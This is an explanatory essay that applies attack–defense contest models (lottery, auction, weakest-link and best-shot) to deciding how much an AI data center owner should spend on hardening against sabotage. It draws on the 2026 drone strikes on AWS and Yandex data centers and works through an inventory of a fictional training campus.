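# Attack–defense contests and how much to invest in hardening against sabotage

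## The decision to harden and the basic contest behind it

In an attack–defense contest, a defender spends to protect something valuable it owns, while a rival, the attacker, spends to disrupt it. How much each side should spend depends on how much the other spends. Economists have applied such contests to computer networks, power grids and oil pipelines, and the same reasoning fits the data centers where companies train and run AI systems.

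The owner of a large AI data center has to decide how much to spend on hardening, which makes sabotage less likely to succeed. Sabotage here means deliberate physical or digital disruption, as distinct from theft. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. A month earlier, Russian operators were reportedly preparing to spend more on physical defenses (Antoniuk 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). How much more they should spend depends partly on how attackers would respond.

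### What the owner is protecting

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers. The processors sit close together in cabinet-like racks so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Removing that much heat takes liquid cooling inside and large chillers outside. The chillers show up on satellite images, so an owner can't really hide the site. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, provides these details and puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. The largest site running in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to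 an estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, in which many chips work together to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use computing power on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release before the final run that produces a named model. One site can also host many jobs at once. A company can therefore lose a building without losing a training run, and vice versa.

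### Storms and rivals

Deciding how much to spend on protection against fire or flood takes fairly simple arithmetic. The owner multiplies the chance of the event by the loss it would cause, and buys protection as long as it lowers this expected loss by more than it costs. The weather does not depend on the owner's plans or on which wall is weakest.

A rival can study the defenses before deciding how to attack. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) quotes the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001: "the terrorists analyze defenses. They plan accordingly." In the paper's model, stronger defenses may lead an attacker to put in more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success, or less effort, because attacking has become less worthwhile. An owner who treats the chance of attack as fixed misses both effects.

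The two kinds of risk can even call for opposite plans. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared them for a defender with several sites and a limited budget. Against chance, the best plan concentrated money on the priority sites where it had the most impact. Against an adversary, the best plan spread money so as to bring down the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matched the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally. (Golany and colleagues used linear impact functions, which sharpen the contrast. With diminishing returns, a defender against storms would spread some of the money too.)

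### What each side has at stake

The defender values the target's survival at v_D, and the attacker values disrupting it at v_A. The value ratio is ρ = v_A/v_D.

A site's yearly cost gives a starting point for v_D. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, or $8.5 billion in all, including a yearly share of the cost of chips and buildings. An owner that loses such a site for a year loses computing it was willing to buy at about that price, plus whatever value it loses by falling behind other AI companies.

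The attacker's stake is much harder to estimate. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on its own data centers, disrupting email, payments and navigation across Russia; Martin expects minimal effect on the global AI race. A state worried about that race would have a different motive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposed deterrence system in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, for fear that an opponent will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would strike: China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity". But it also allows that a state might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly improving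 itself very quickly. If so, v_A for the same building could rise from modest to enormous within a year.

### From spending to odds

A contest success function is the formula that turns both sides' spending into the probability that the target survives. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to a production function, the economist's formula for turning inputs into output, except that the output is a probability and one side's input works against the other's. Writing d for the defender's spending and a for the attacker's, the most common form is:

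probability of survival = d^m / (d^m + a^m)

The exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a spending advantage raises the chance of winning. If the defender spends twice as much as the attacker, the target survives with probability 59% when m = 0.5, 67% when m = 1 and 89% when m = 3. When m is near 0, the probability is close to 50% regardless of what either side spends.

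In the lottery contest, m = 1 and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if every dollar bought one raffle ticket. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches the auction contest, in which the side that spends more is certain to win.

The lottery form can be derived from an assumption about luck. Suppose each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random luck factor, drawn from an exponential distribution (small values common, large ones rare), and the better performance wins. Each side's chance of winning then equals its share of total spending. Jia and colleagues credit this derivation to Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley.

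The formula comes from the economics of lobbying. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win a prize, such as a government favor, without producing anything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that military combat, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits have the same structure. After September 2001, many scholars applied game theory to terrorism, as *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) observed. Powell (2007), for example, in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, worked out how a government should divide its money among sites when border defense or intelligence work can protect all of them at once, and when it does not know which sites the attacker prefers.

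### Solving the one-target lottery contest

Take a single target and m = 1. Each side wants the largest expected gain after costs:

defender: v_D · d/(d + a) − d

attacker: v_A · a/(d + a) − a

An equilibrium is a pair of amounts at which neither side could do better by changing only its own amount. Finding it takes five steps.

1. The defender keeps adding money until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected value. Differentiating the defender's gain with respect to d gives v_D · a/(d + a)² = 1.
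2. The same reasoning for the attacker gives v_A · d/(d + a)² = 1.
3. Both left-hand sides equal 1, so v_D · a = v_A · d, and therefore a/d = v_A/v_D = ρ. The two sides spend in proportion to their stakes.
4. Putting a = ρd into the first equation gives d = v_D · ρ/(1 + ρ)².
5. The survival probability d/(d + a) becomes 1/(1 + ρ).

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) gives a solution for several targets, taken from earlier work by Derek Clark and Kai Konrad. With one target, that solution reduces to the same amounts.

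Suppose disruption is worth a tenth as much to the attacker as survival is to the defender, so ρ = 0.1. For every $100 at stake for the defender, the defender spends $8.30, the attacker spends 83 cents, and the target survives with probability 91%. With equal stakes, ρ = 1, each side spends $25 and the target survives half the time. This is wasteful because the two sides together spend half the target's value, and the odds are the same as if neither had spent anything. At ρ = 10 the defender again spends $8.30, but now because the target has only a 9% chance of survival and spending more would not save it.

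The defender's share, ρ/(1 + ρ)², is at most 1/4 because (1 + ρ)² − 4ρ = (1 − ρ)², which cannot be negative. The share equals 1/4 only when ρ = 1.

The bound also holds when the attacker spends something other than its equilibrium amount. Solving step 1 for d gives the defender's best reply to any attack, d = √(v_D · a) − a, which peaks at v_D/4 when the attacker also spends v_D/4. If the attacker spends more than that, the best reply shrinks, and it is zero once the attacker spends v_D or more. So in a lottery contest, an owner who values a site at $10 billion and plans to spend $3 billion protecting it is overspending, however little the owner knows about the attacker.

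The odds depend only on the ratio of the stakes. Doubling both stakes doubles both budgets and leaves the survival probability unchanged. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) similarly proves that, for a broader family of success functions, a single battle has a unique equilibrium in which each player's payoff, as a fraction of what winning is worth to that player, depends only on the ratio of the two values. In the lottery contest, the defender's fraction is 1/(1 + ρ)², which is 83% at ρ = 0.1 and 25% at ρ = 1.

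### How decisiveness changes the answer

The bound of one quarter is specific to the lottery contest (m = 1). For any m up to 1, the same five steps give a survival probability of 1/(1 + ρ^m) and a defender's share of mρ^m/(1 + ρ^m)², which is at most m/4.

In the auction contest, by contrast, no fixed pair of spending amounts is stable, because the side about to lose would either outspend the other by a dollar or save its money. Kovenock and Roberson showed that both sides randomize instead. For one target, with the defender's stake at least as large as the attacker's, the defender picks an amount at random between zero and v_A. The attacker spends nothing with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks from the same range. On average the defender spends a fraction ρ/2 of v_D, and the target survives with probability 1 − ρ/2.

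| Contest | Spent, ρ = 0.1 | Survival, ρ = 0.1 | Spent, ρ = 1 | Survival, ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 0.5 | 9.1% | 76% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Lottery (m = 1) | 8.3% | 91% | 25% | 50% |
| Auction (average) | 5% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

A defender who values the target far more than the attacker does is safer and spends less when the contest is decisive, meaning that the outcome depends heavily on who spends more. If the two sides value the target equally, greater decisiveness only makes both spend more.

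The formula also treats a dollar of attack and a dollar of defense as equally effective. Hirshleifer makes this simplification openly, and Jia and colleagues drop it by giving each side a coefficient. If each attacking dollar is as effective as e defending dollars, eρ replaces ρ in both lottery results. If an attacker cares a tenth as much as the defender but each attacking dollar is ten times as effective, the defender is in the same position as if ρ were 1 and the dollars were equally effective.

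Hirshleifer's more basic objection was that in the ratio form neither side ever spends zero, because a single cent is certain to beat an opponent who spends nothing. The model therefore predicts at least a small attack on every target that anyone would like to see disrupted, which plainly doesn't happen. His alternative makes the odds depend on the difference between d and a. In his example, with stakes of 400 and 100, the side with more to lose spends about 66, and the other spends nothing and still wins 6.7% of the time. He thought the ratio form suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference form suited places with refuges and imperfect information. A large, fixed, visible data center looks more like the open battlefield, but the lottery solution is still a safer guide for an owner who already has a determined rival than for one who may have none.

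### Three assumptions

The lottery solution above rests on one target, simultaneous choice and known values.

Most large operators have several sites to defend, and each site has several parts. Defending a site may require every part to hold (a weakest-link defense) or only one (a best-shot defense).

Zhuang and Bier note that choices count as simultaneous if neither side knows the other's decision when making its own, even if they act at different times. Walls and fences are visible, though, so a defender who builds them may in effect be choosing first.

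The assumption that values are known may be the weakest of the three. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) gives an example in which the defender ranks American airports by departures, with Chicago first, while the attacker goes by city population and picks Los Angeles. Protecting the first airport on the defender's list then has no benefit until the second is protected too. Zhuang and Bier are less concerned, citing work in which a defender unsure of the attacker's values hedges a little and the game otherwise stays much the same. Both can be right, since a defender will hedge if it knows it is guessing, but not if it mistakes its own ranking for the attacker's.

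Even with a single target, the mistake can be expensive. Suppose the owner believes ρ is 0.1 when it is 1. The owner spends $8.30 per $100 at stake, an attacker who anticipates this spends about $20.50, and the target survives 29% of the time instead of 50%.

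## List what a rival could disrupt, using the data center attacks of 2026

The lottery contest had a single target with one value for each side, but a data center has many parts, and losing a cheap one can stop as much work as losing a whole building. So before using a contest model, an owner needs to list the parts and record what work stops without each one, how long it takes to replace, and who could reach it.

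The defender's stake depends on what work would stop if a part were lost and how long the part would take to replace. If the loss halts work worth $1 million a day and a replacement takes 200 days, the owner has $200 million at stake, even if the part costs only $2 million. The rivals in the contest are those who could reach the part. A fence may stop an intruder, but not a missile or a dishonest supplier.

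A rival could disrupt an AI training site's buildings, power, cooling, network links, chips, chip supply, staff, software, data, and checkpoints (saved model states from which training can restart). The data center attacks of 2026 provide real recovery times for several of these.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, unidentified "objects" struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and started a fire, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Within days Iran had also hit a second AWS data center in the UAE and one in Bahrain. All three went offline, and banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate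 air strikes on data centers in any war.

AWS said that the strikes had damaged structures and disrupted the power supply, and that firefighting had caused water damage in some places. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes that statement and follows the recovery up to September. An owner who lists only the equipment within reach of an explosion will underestimate what a rival could disrupt.

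In April AWS told customers that its Bahrain cluster was unavailable and that they should restore their backups elsewhere. Iran attacked Bahrain again in July. ACLED, which monitors armed conflicts, recorded strikes on an Amazon data center on July 22 and 24, and on a telecom company's data center that hosted AWS services on July 18 and 21, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026). Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main hub in the country with cruise missiles, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, says satellite images confirm damage at two Amazon sites there, but not their destruction. Because the cluster was already unavailable in April, the July strikes may have delayed its return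 more than they interrupted anyone's work. An owner can't assume that an attacker will wait until repairs are finished.

On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS announced that some of the loss was permanent. It could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE availability zones, or only in Bahrain. An availability zone is one or more data centers with separate power and network connections, which keep a failure in one zone from spreading to others. Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a loss of access at two of the three facilities hit in March. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

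Availability zones protect customers against accidents, which rarely strike several zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain spanned multiple zones and was more than even its multi-zone services could withstand. Two copies in nearby buildings may therefore count as one part in the inventory if the same attacker can reach both.

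### Yandex and the Ukrainian data centers

In late September Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers. One attack, on September 23, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Ukraine's reply came two weeks later. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, gives the sequence:

- On the night of October 7–8, drones hit the Yandex data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. A fire broke out and the site shut down.
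- On October 9, drones damaged part of a second data center, in Kaluga.
- On October 11, a strike on a third, in Vladimir, shut it down completely.

Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centers, and those three had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. The strike at Kaluga knocked out several modules but not the others, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The attacks left some users unable to access their money and people in Kazakhstan unable to order taxis, and they caused problems with continuous glucose monitoring services used by diabetics.

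Yandex's services recovered at very different speeds. Search, maps, mail and taxi booking had begun to return by October 11, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). The key functions of every service were working again by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Disk, the file storage service, took longer, with users able to access 99.99% of their files by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

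Replacing the equipment will take longer still. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Other companies expected server prices to rise, partly because computing capacity was already short. Replacement time depends partly on how many others want the same equipment.

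Yandex could not recover 2.84% of customer data in Yandex Cloud, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. The loss may be about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines and is spreading its cloud over more locations, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

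The most relevant evidence for AI training comes from the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its models. Two were reportedly at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, the two sites that shut down completely. On October 16 Martin expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because the machines run on American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three were undamaged, that it had moved them to safer sites, and that they would resume training language models once they were running again, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026). Yandex has reason to reassure its customers, but if its account is right, a strike can shut down a data center without destroying the most valuable equipment inside, so the inventory should list chips separately from the building that houses them.

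Yandex bore only part of the losses. It withdrew its revenue forecast for the year and waived cloud fees until the end of October, but it also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes. An owner that can pass losses on to customers has less at stake, and in the lottery contest a defender that values a target less than its attacker does will spend less when its stake shrinks. Whoever draws up the inventory therefore needs to state whose losses it counts. A government deciding whether to subsidize protection would include the people who couldn't pay for food, while a company might not.

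Ukraine also hit a Sberbank data center that was still under construction and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. The experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years. That is consistent with the quick return of Yandex's services, because a company can restart a service on surviving machines long before it rebuilds a site.

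### What carries over to AI training

Martin argues that data centers are vulnerable because they are large, stay in one place and depend on closely integrated systems. The 2026 attacks fit this argument well. Attackers found the sites, returned to some of them, and caused losses that lasted months longer than the fires. Most sites' existing security was of little use. Kahn notes that fences, access controls and cameras guard against people on the ground, while much of the cooling and power equipment stands exposed outside the server halls.

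Although a data center is fixed in place, its computers can sometimes be moved. Yandex moved three supercomputers in under three weeks, but only because it had somewhere else to plug them in. The New Carlisle campus has about nine times the capacity of all three damaged Yandex sites together, and few owners could find enough spare power and liquid cooling at short notice to relocate that many computers.

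None of the sites belonged to a frontier training project, and most ran cloud services. A cloud customer can often restart in another region because its work is small compared with the region's spare capacity. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, so it can't resume from a safe copy of the model unless there is somewhere to run it. But a three-week pause in training only delays a product, which is less serious than a pause in payments that leaves people without money for food. The AWS and Yandex records are therefore a better guide to how long equipment takes to replace than to how much an interruption would harm an AI company.

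The 2026 attacks are also a poor guide to how likely an attack is. All three attackers were at war, and none said it attacked to slow a rival's AI training. Iran accused Amazon of supporting the US military, Russia claimed that Ukrainian data centers supported Ukraine's armed forces, and Ukraine was retaliating.

The cases also don't show how often an attack succeeds, because drones that missed or that defenders shot down rarely lead to a news story about a data center. Nobody outside the two militaries knows how many attempts there were, so three damaged sites out of six doesn't mean that a Yandex site had a 50% chance of survival. The cases therefore don't reduce the uncertainty about the decisiveness m.

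### Threats short of war in the United States

An American owner probably has less reason to worry about missiles than one in the Gulf, but people can attack a data center in other ways. In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty in a plot to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, after the FBI caught him collecting what he thought were explosives from one of its undercover employees. Insiders, hackers and suppliers may not need to break in, and they could also tamper with a training run without visibly stopping it.

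The most detailed public assessment is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which the report values at $2 billion. The site's security lead, asked how long it would take to get back online, answered, "A year? Six months at least." The report also says that many critical components are on multi-year back-order, and that American data centers depend heavily on Chinese manufacturers for transformers, generators and other equipment.

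A state that might sabotage a site can also delay the repair if it makes the spare parts. Harris and Harris predict that China will put its own data centers first when parts are scarce, which seems likely enough.

This report is best treated as a well-connected group's list of things to check. Its recovery estimate of six months to a year has held up fairly well: AWS was still replacing equipment after six months, and the outside estimate for Yandex was about the same. The cost estimate is much less certain. It rests on the judgment of a few unnamed people about one site, and outsiders can't check it because of the heavy, though sensible, redactions. The strikes of 2026 don't test it, since armed forces carried them out. The report also argues for urgent government action, and its strongest language concerns threats that nobody has yet carried out against an American AI data center.

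According to one of the operators, simple and cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. The basic contest model assumes that spending a little more on defense always adds a little safety. But at a site with an obvious gap, the first few thousand dollars may add more safety than the next few million. An owner should close such gaps first, then use the contest formula for the remaining spending.

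### An inventory for a fictional campus

Larkfield is an invented training campus with four identical buildings, each supplying 100 megawatts to its computers. Buildings A, B and C work together on one large training run. Building D runs experiments but can replace any of the other three within a week. All four share one substation, and on-site generators can power only a safe shutdown. The owner keeps a second copy of the training data at another site and sends a checkpoint there daily.

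At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, Larkfield's computing costs $3.4 billion a year, or about $9.3 million a day. The table multiplies the share of computing that stops by the time to replace the part. It leaves out the price of new equipment and the cost of falling behind other companies, so the amounts are low estimates of what the owner could lose.

The replacement times are also invented, but each has a basis. Two years for a building matches the construction time of the Stargate site in Abilene. Six months for chips and cooling comes from the estimate for Yandex's equipment, and a year for the substation is the upper end of the range the security lead gave.

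| Part | What its loss stops | Time to replace | Lost computing | Who could reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One building and its chips | A quarter of the campus; the training run for up to a week | 24 months | $1.7 billion | Armed forces |
| Shared substation | Everything | 12 months | $3.4 billion | Armed forces, intruders, suppliers |
| Cooling for one building | A quarter of the campus; the training run for up to a week | 6 months | $425 million | Armed forces, intruders, hackers |
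| Chips in one building | A quarter of the campus; the training run for up to a week | 6 months | $425 million | Insiders, suppliers |
| Future chip deliveries | Next year's expansion | 12 months | None at first | Suppliers, governments |
| Network between buildings | The training run | 2 weeks | $98 million | Intruders, insiders |
| Outside network links | Transfers in and out; training continues | 1 week | Little | Intruders, hackers |
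| Control software | Everything | 2 weeks | $130 million | Hackers, insiders, suppliers |
| Specialist staff | Repairs and restarts | 6 months | Depends on what else fails | Anyone able to threaten or recruit them |
| Training data on site | The training run | 1 week, from the second copy | $49 million | Hackers, insiders |
| Checkpoints on site | Up to one day of training progress | 1 day, by repeating the work | $7 million | Hackers, insiders |

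The amounts can't be added together, because a building that has already lost power loses nothing more when its cooling fails. They also depend on precautions the owner has already taken. Without the daily copy at another site, losing the checkpoints 60 days into the run would cost about $420 million instead of $7 million.

The attacker could value the same targets differently. Losing Building A would cost the owner $1.7 billion, half as much as losing the substation. But a rival that wanted only to delay the training run would gain a week from destroying Building A and a year from destroying the substation. The value ratio ρ can therefore differ widely between parts of the same campus, and an owner who protects them in order of its own losses may spend too much on the buildings.

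## Work out whether every part must hold or only one

Losing Larkfield's substation stops the whole campus, while losing one campus building stops the training run for a week at most, because Building D can take over. How much a part is worth protecting therefore depends on what the other parts can do without it. The one-target contest leaves this dependence out. Before setting a budget, an owner has to work out which combinations of losses would stop the work.

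### Weakest links and best shots

The names for the two extreme cases come from the study of public goods, which everyone in a community shares no matter who pays. Suppose the landowners on an island each build one stretch of a dike. Water comes in over the lowest stretch, so the landowner who built it determines how safe the whole island is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule. Under his best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone benefits from the best one they find.

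He found that people skimp less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more under the best-shot rule. A landowner who builds a low stretch of flood barrier floods his own fields, while a laboratory that does nothing can hope that another succeeds. This matters for data centers whose parts have different owners. If a utility owns the substation and shares in the losses from a shutdown, it has a reason to match the data center's own precautions but little reason to exceed them.

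Hirshleifer's landowners faced only the sea, but Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who has to win only one. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton, the IRA described its position the same way: "We only have to be lucky once." Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, quote that statement to illustrate that targets can form a weakest-link system without being physically connected. If voters will throw out a government after a single successful attack, every target in the country has to hold. A company is in a similar position if one act of sabotage at any site would lose it its largest customer.

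A best-shot defense is the same contest with the roles exchanged. If either of two campuses can do all the work, the attacker has to knock out both, so now the attacker is the one who must win everywhere. Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, point out that one solution therefore covers both cases, once the labels are swapped. (Engineers know the two structures as series and parallel systems.)

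Many real systems fit neither case. A cloud company whose customers each use one data center loses some revenue with each site it loses, but no single loss is decisive. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, show that when each side's gains and costs add up across targets, every target is a separate contest. The owner can therefore apply the one-target formulas to each site. The rest of this section covers work that stops altogether, such as a training run.

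### The lottery contest with several indispensable parts

Take n parts that must all hold. The defender spends d_i on part i, the attacker spends a_i, and luck at one part is independent of luck at the others. The probability P that the whole system survives is the product of the n separate probabilities d_i/(d_i + a_i). Each side again wants the largest expected gain after costs:

defender: v_D · P − (d_1 + … + d_n)

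attacker: v_A · (1 − P) − (a_1 + … + a_n)

The solution follows the same path as with one target.

1. One more defending dollar on part i raises P by a fraction a_i/[d_i(d_i + a_i)] of itself. The defender stops adding money when v_D · P · a_i/[d_i(d_i + a_i)] = 1.
2. One more attacking dollar lowers P by a fraction 1/(d_i + a_i) of itself. The attacker stops when v_A · P/(d_i + a_i) = 1.
3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives a_i = ρd_i. On every part the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes, so each part holds with probability 1/(1 + ρ), exactly as a single target would.
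4. All n parts hold with probability P = 1/(1 + ρ)^n.
5. Putting these results into step 2 gives d_i = v_D · ρ/(1 + ρ)^(n+1). The defender's total is n times that, or a fraction nρ/(1 + ρ)^(n+1) of v_D.

Clark and Konrad found this equilibrium, and Kovenock and colleagues later proved that there is no other.

Suppose survival is worth five times as much to the defender as disruption is to the attacker, so ρ = 0.2. With one part, the defender spends 14% of the system's value and the system survives 83% of the time. With five parts that must all hold, the defender spends 33% and the system survives only 40% of the time.

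Each of the five parts still holds 83% of the time, but the chance that all five hold is the product of their individual chances, or 40%. The defender spends 6.7% of v_D on each part, less than half of what a single target would get, because money spent saving the substation is wasted if the control software fails. The attacker cuts its spending on each part in the same proportion, so the odds at each part don't change.

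| Parts that must all hold (ρ = 0.2) | Defender spends | System survives | Defender's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 83% | 69% |
| 2 | 23% | 69% | 46% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 29% |
| 4 | 32% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 7% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The last column is survival minus spending, as a percentage of v_D. The formula is [1 − (n − 1)ρ]/(1 + ρ)^(n+1), which is positive only if ρ is below 1/(n − 1). At ρ = 0.2, the net gain falls to zero when there are six parts. An owner with eleven indispensable parts needs to value the system at least ten times as much as the attacker values disrupting it, or the defense costs more than it saves.

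The ceiling on spending also rises with the number of parts. With one target, no attack could justify spending more than a quarter of v_D. With n parts, by step 1, the best amount to spend on each part is v_D · P times the chance that this part falls. Adding these amounts up and taking the largest possible total gives a ceiling of (n/(n + 1))^(n+1) as a share of v_D. That is 30% for two parts and 33% for five, and it never passes 37%. So a long list of indispensable parts is a weak argument for a very large security budget, and past a certain length it is a reason to have fewer such parts.

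### Past the threshold

Suppose the system has ten indispensable parts and ρ is still 0.2. An owner who followed the formulas above would spend 27% of v_D for a 16% chance of survival, which is worse than spending nothing.

But giving up for certain isn't stable either. If the attacker knew that the defender had given up, it would spend next to nothing, and the defender could then save the whole system for very little. In Clark and Konrad's solution, the defender chooses at random. It protects all ten parts with probability 1/[(n − 1)ρ], here 56%, spending 35% of v_D, and otherwise spends nothing. The attacker always attacks all ten parts, spending a total of 3.9% of v_D. The system survives 35% of the time when the defender protects it and 19% of the time overall, and on average the defender gains nothing.

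The random choice is more naturally read as variation among owners than as a board of directors deciding by chance whether to have a security department. Some owners in this position protect their systems, others don't, and an attacker can't tell which is which. Under either reading, the result that matters to an owner is the expected gain of zero, because it means that hardening alone can't make the system worth defending.

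Better defensive technology raises the limit on how many parts are worth defending but doesn't remove it. If each defending dollar becomes twice as effective, the effect is the same as lowering ρ from 0.2 to 0.1, and the limit rises from six parts to eleven. Clark and Konrad conclude that even a defender with an advantage at every part ends up with nothing if there are enough parts.

Even specialists have missed this threshold. In a 2012 comment, Kovenock and Roberson showed that an influential 2008 paper by Kjell Hausken had used formulas of this kind well outside the range in which they describe an equilibrium. They list some twenty later papers that rely on his result to assume that both sides spread their money evenly over all the parts. Anyone borrowing a formula from this literature should first check that the defender's expected gain isn't negative.

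With a best-shot defense, the threshold applies to the attacker. Suppose either of two campuses is enough and ρ = 0.2. In Clark and Konrad's solution with the roles swapped, the attacker attacks only 20% of the time. It has to win at both campuses, and does so in only a quarter of its attacks. The defender spends 5% of v_D, and the system survives 95% of the time. With five interchangeable campuses, the defender spends 1.6% and survival rises to 98%. These amounts exclude the price of the spare campuses, which will usually be far larger than the security budget.

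### When the bigger spender always wins

In the lottery contest, an attacker who needs only one success still attacks every part, because each part is a separate draw and the first dollar spent against it is the most productive. In the auction contest, the side that spends more on a part takes it for certain. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, prove that in every equilibrium of this contest the attacker strikes at most one indispensable part, chosen at random, while a defender who competes at all has to cover every one of them.

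The threshold is v_D ≥ n · v_A, or ρ ≤ 1/n, which is slightly stricter than in the lottery contest. When ρ is below 1/n, the attacker attacks with probability nρ, picking one part at random and spending a random amount between zero and v_A on it. The defender also draws a random amount from that range and can spend that amount on every part. With five parts and ρ = 0.1, the attacker attacks half the time, the defender spends 25% of v_D on average, and the system survives 75% of the time. When ρ is above 1/n, the attacker always attacks, and the defender spends nothing with probability 1 − 1/(nρ).

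The attacker has to keep both the target and the size of the attack unpredictable. If the defender knew which part would be attacked, it would move all its money there, and the attacker would do better attacking another part. If the defender knew the size of the attack, it would spend just enough to match it, and the attack would be wasted because the defender wins ties in this model. The defender's spending has to be unpredictable too, since an attacker who knew the level of protection would know exactly how much to spend.

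It is less obvious why the attacker doesn't strike two parts at once. The defender raises and lowers its protection on all parts together. Suppose the attacker spends 30 against the substation and 20 against the control software. If the defender's level that day is below 30, the attacker wins at the substation and doesn't need the second attack. If it is 30 or above, both attacks fail. The 20 never makes a difference. (In laboratory tests, many people playing the attacker struck a single part even under lottery rules, where the theory tells them to attack everything.)

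Kovenock and Roberson cite a proof that, for a single target, every contest with decisiveness m above 2 leads to the same average spending and expected gains as the auction contest. The next table compares one part with five at ρ = 0.2, which is exactly the auction threshold for five parts.

| Contest | Spent, one part | Survival, one part | Spent, five parts | Survival, five parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
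| m = 0.5 | 11% | 69% | 12% | 16% |
| Lottery (m = 1) | 14% | 83% | 33% | 40% |
| Auction (average) | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

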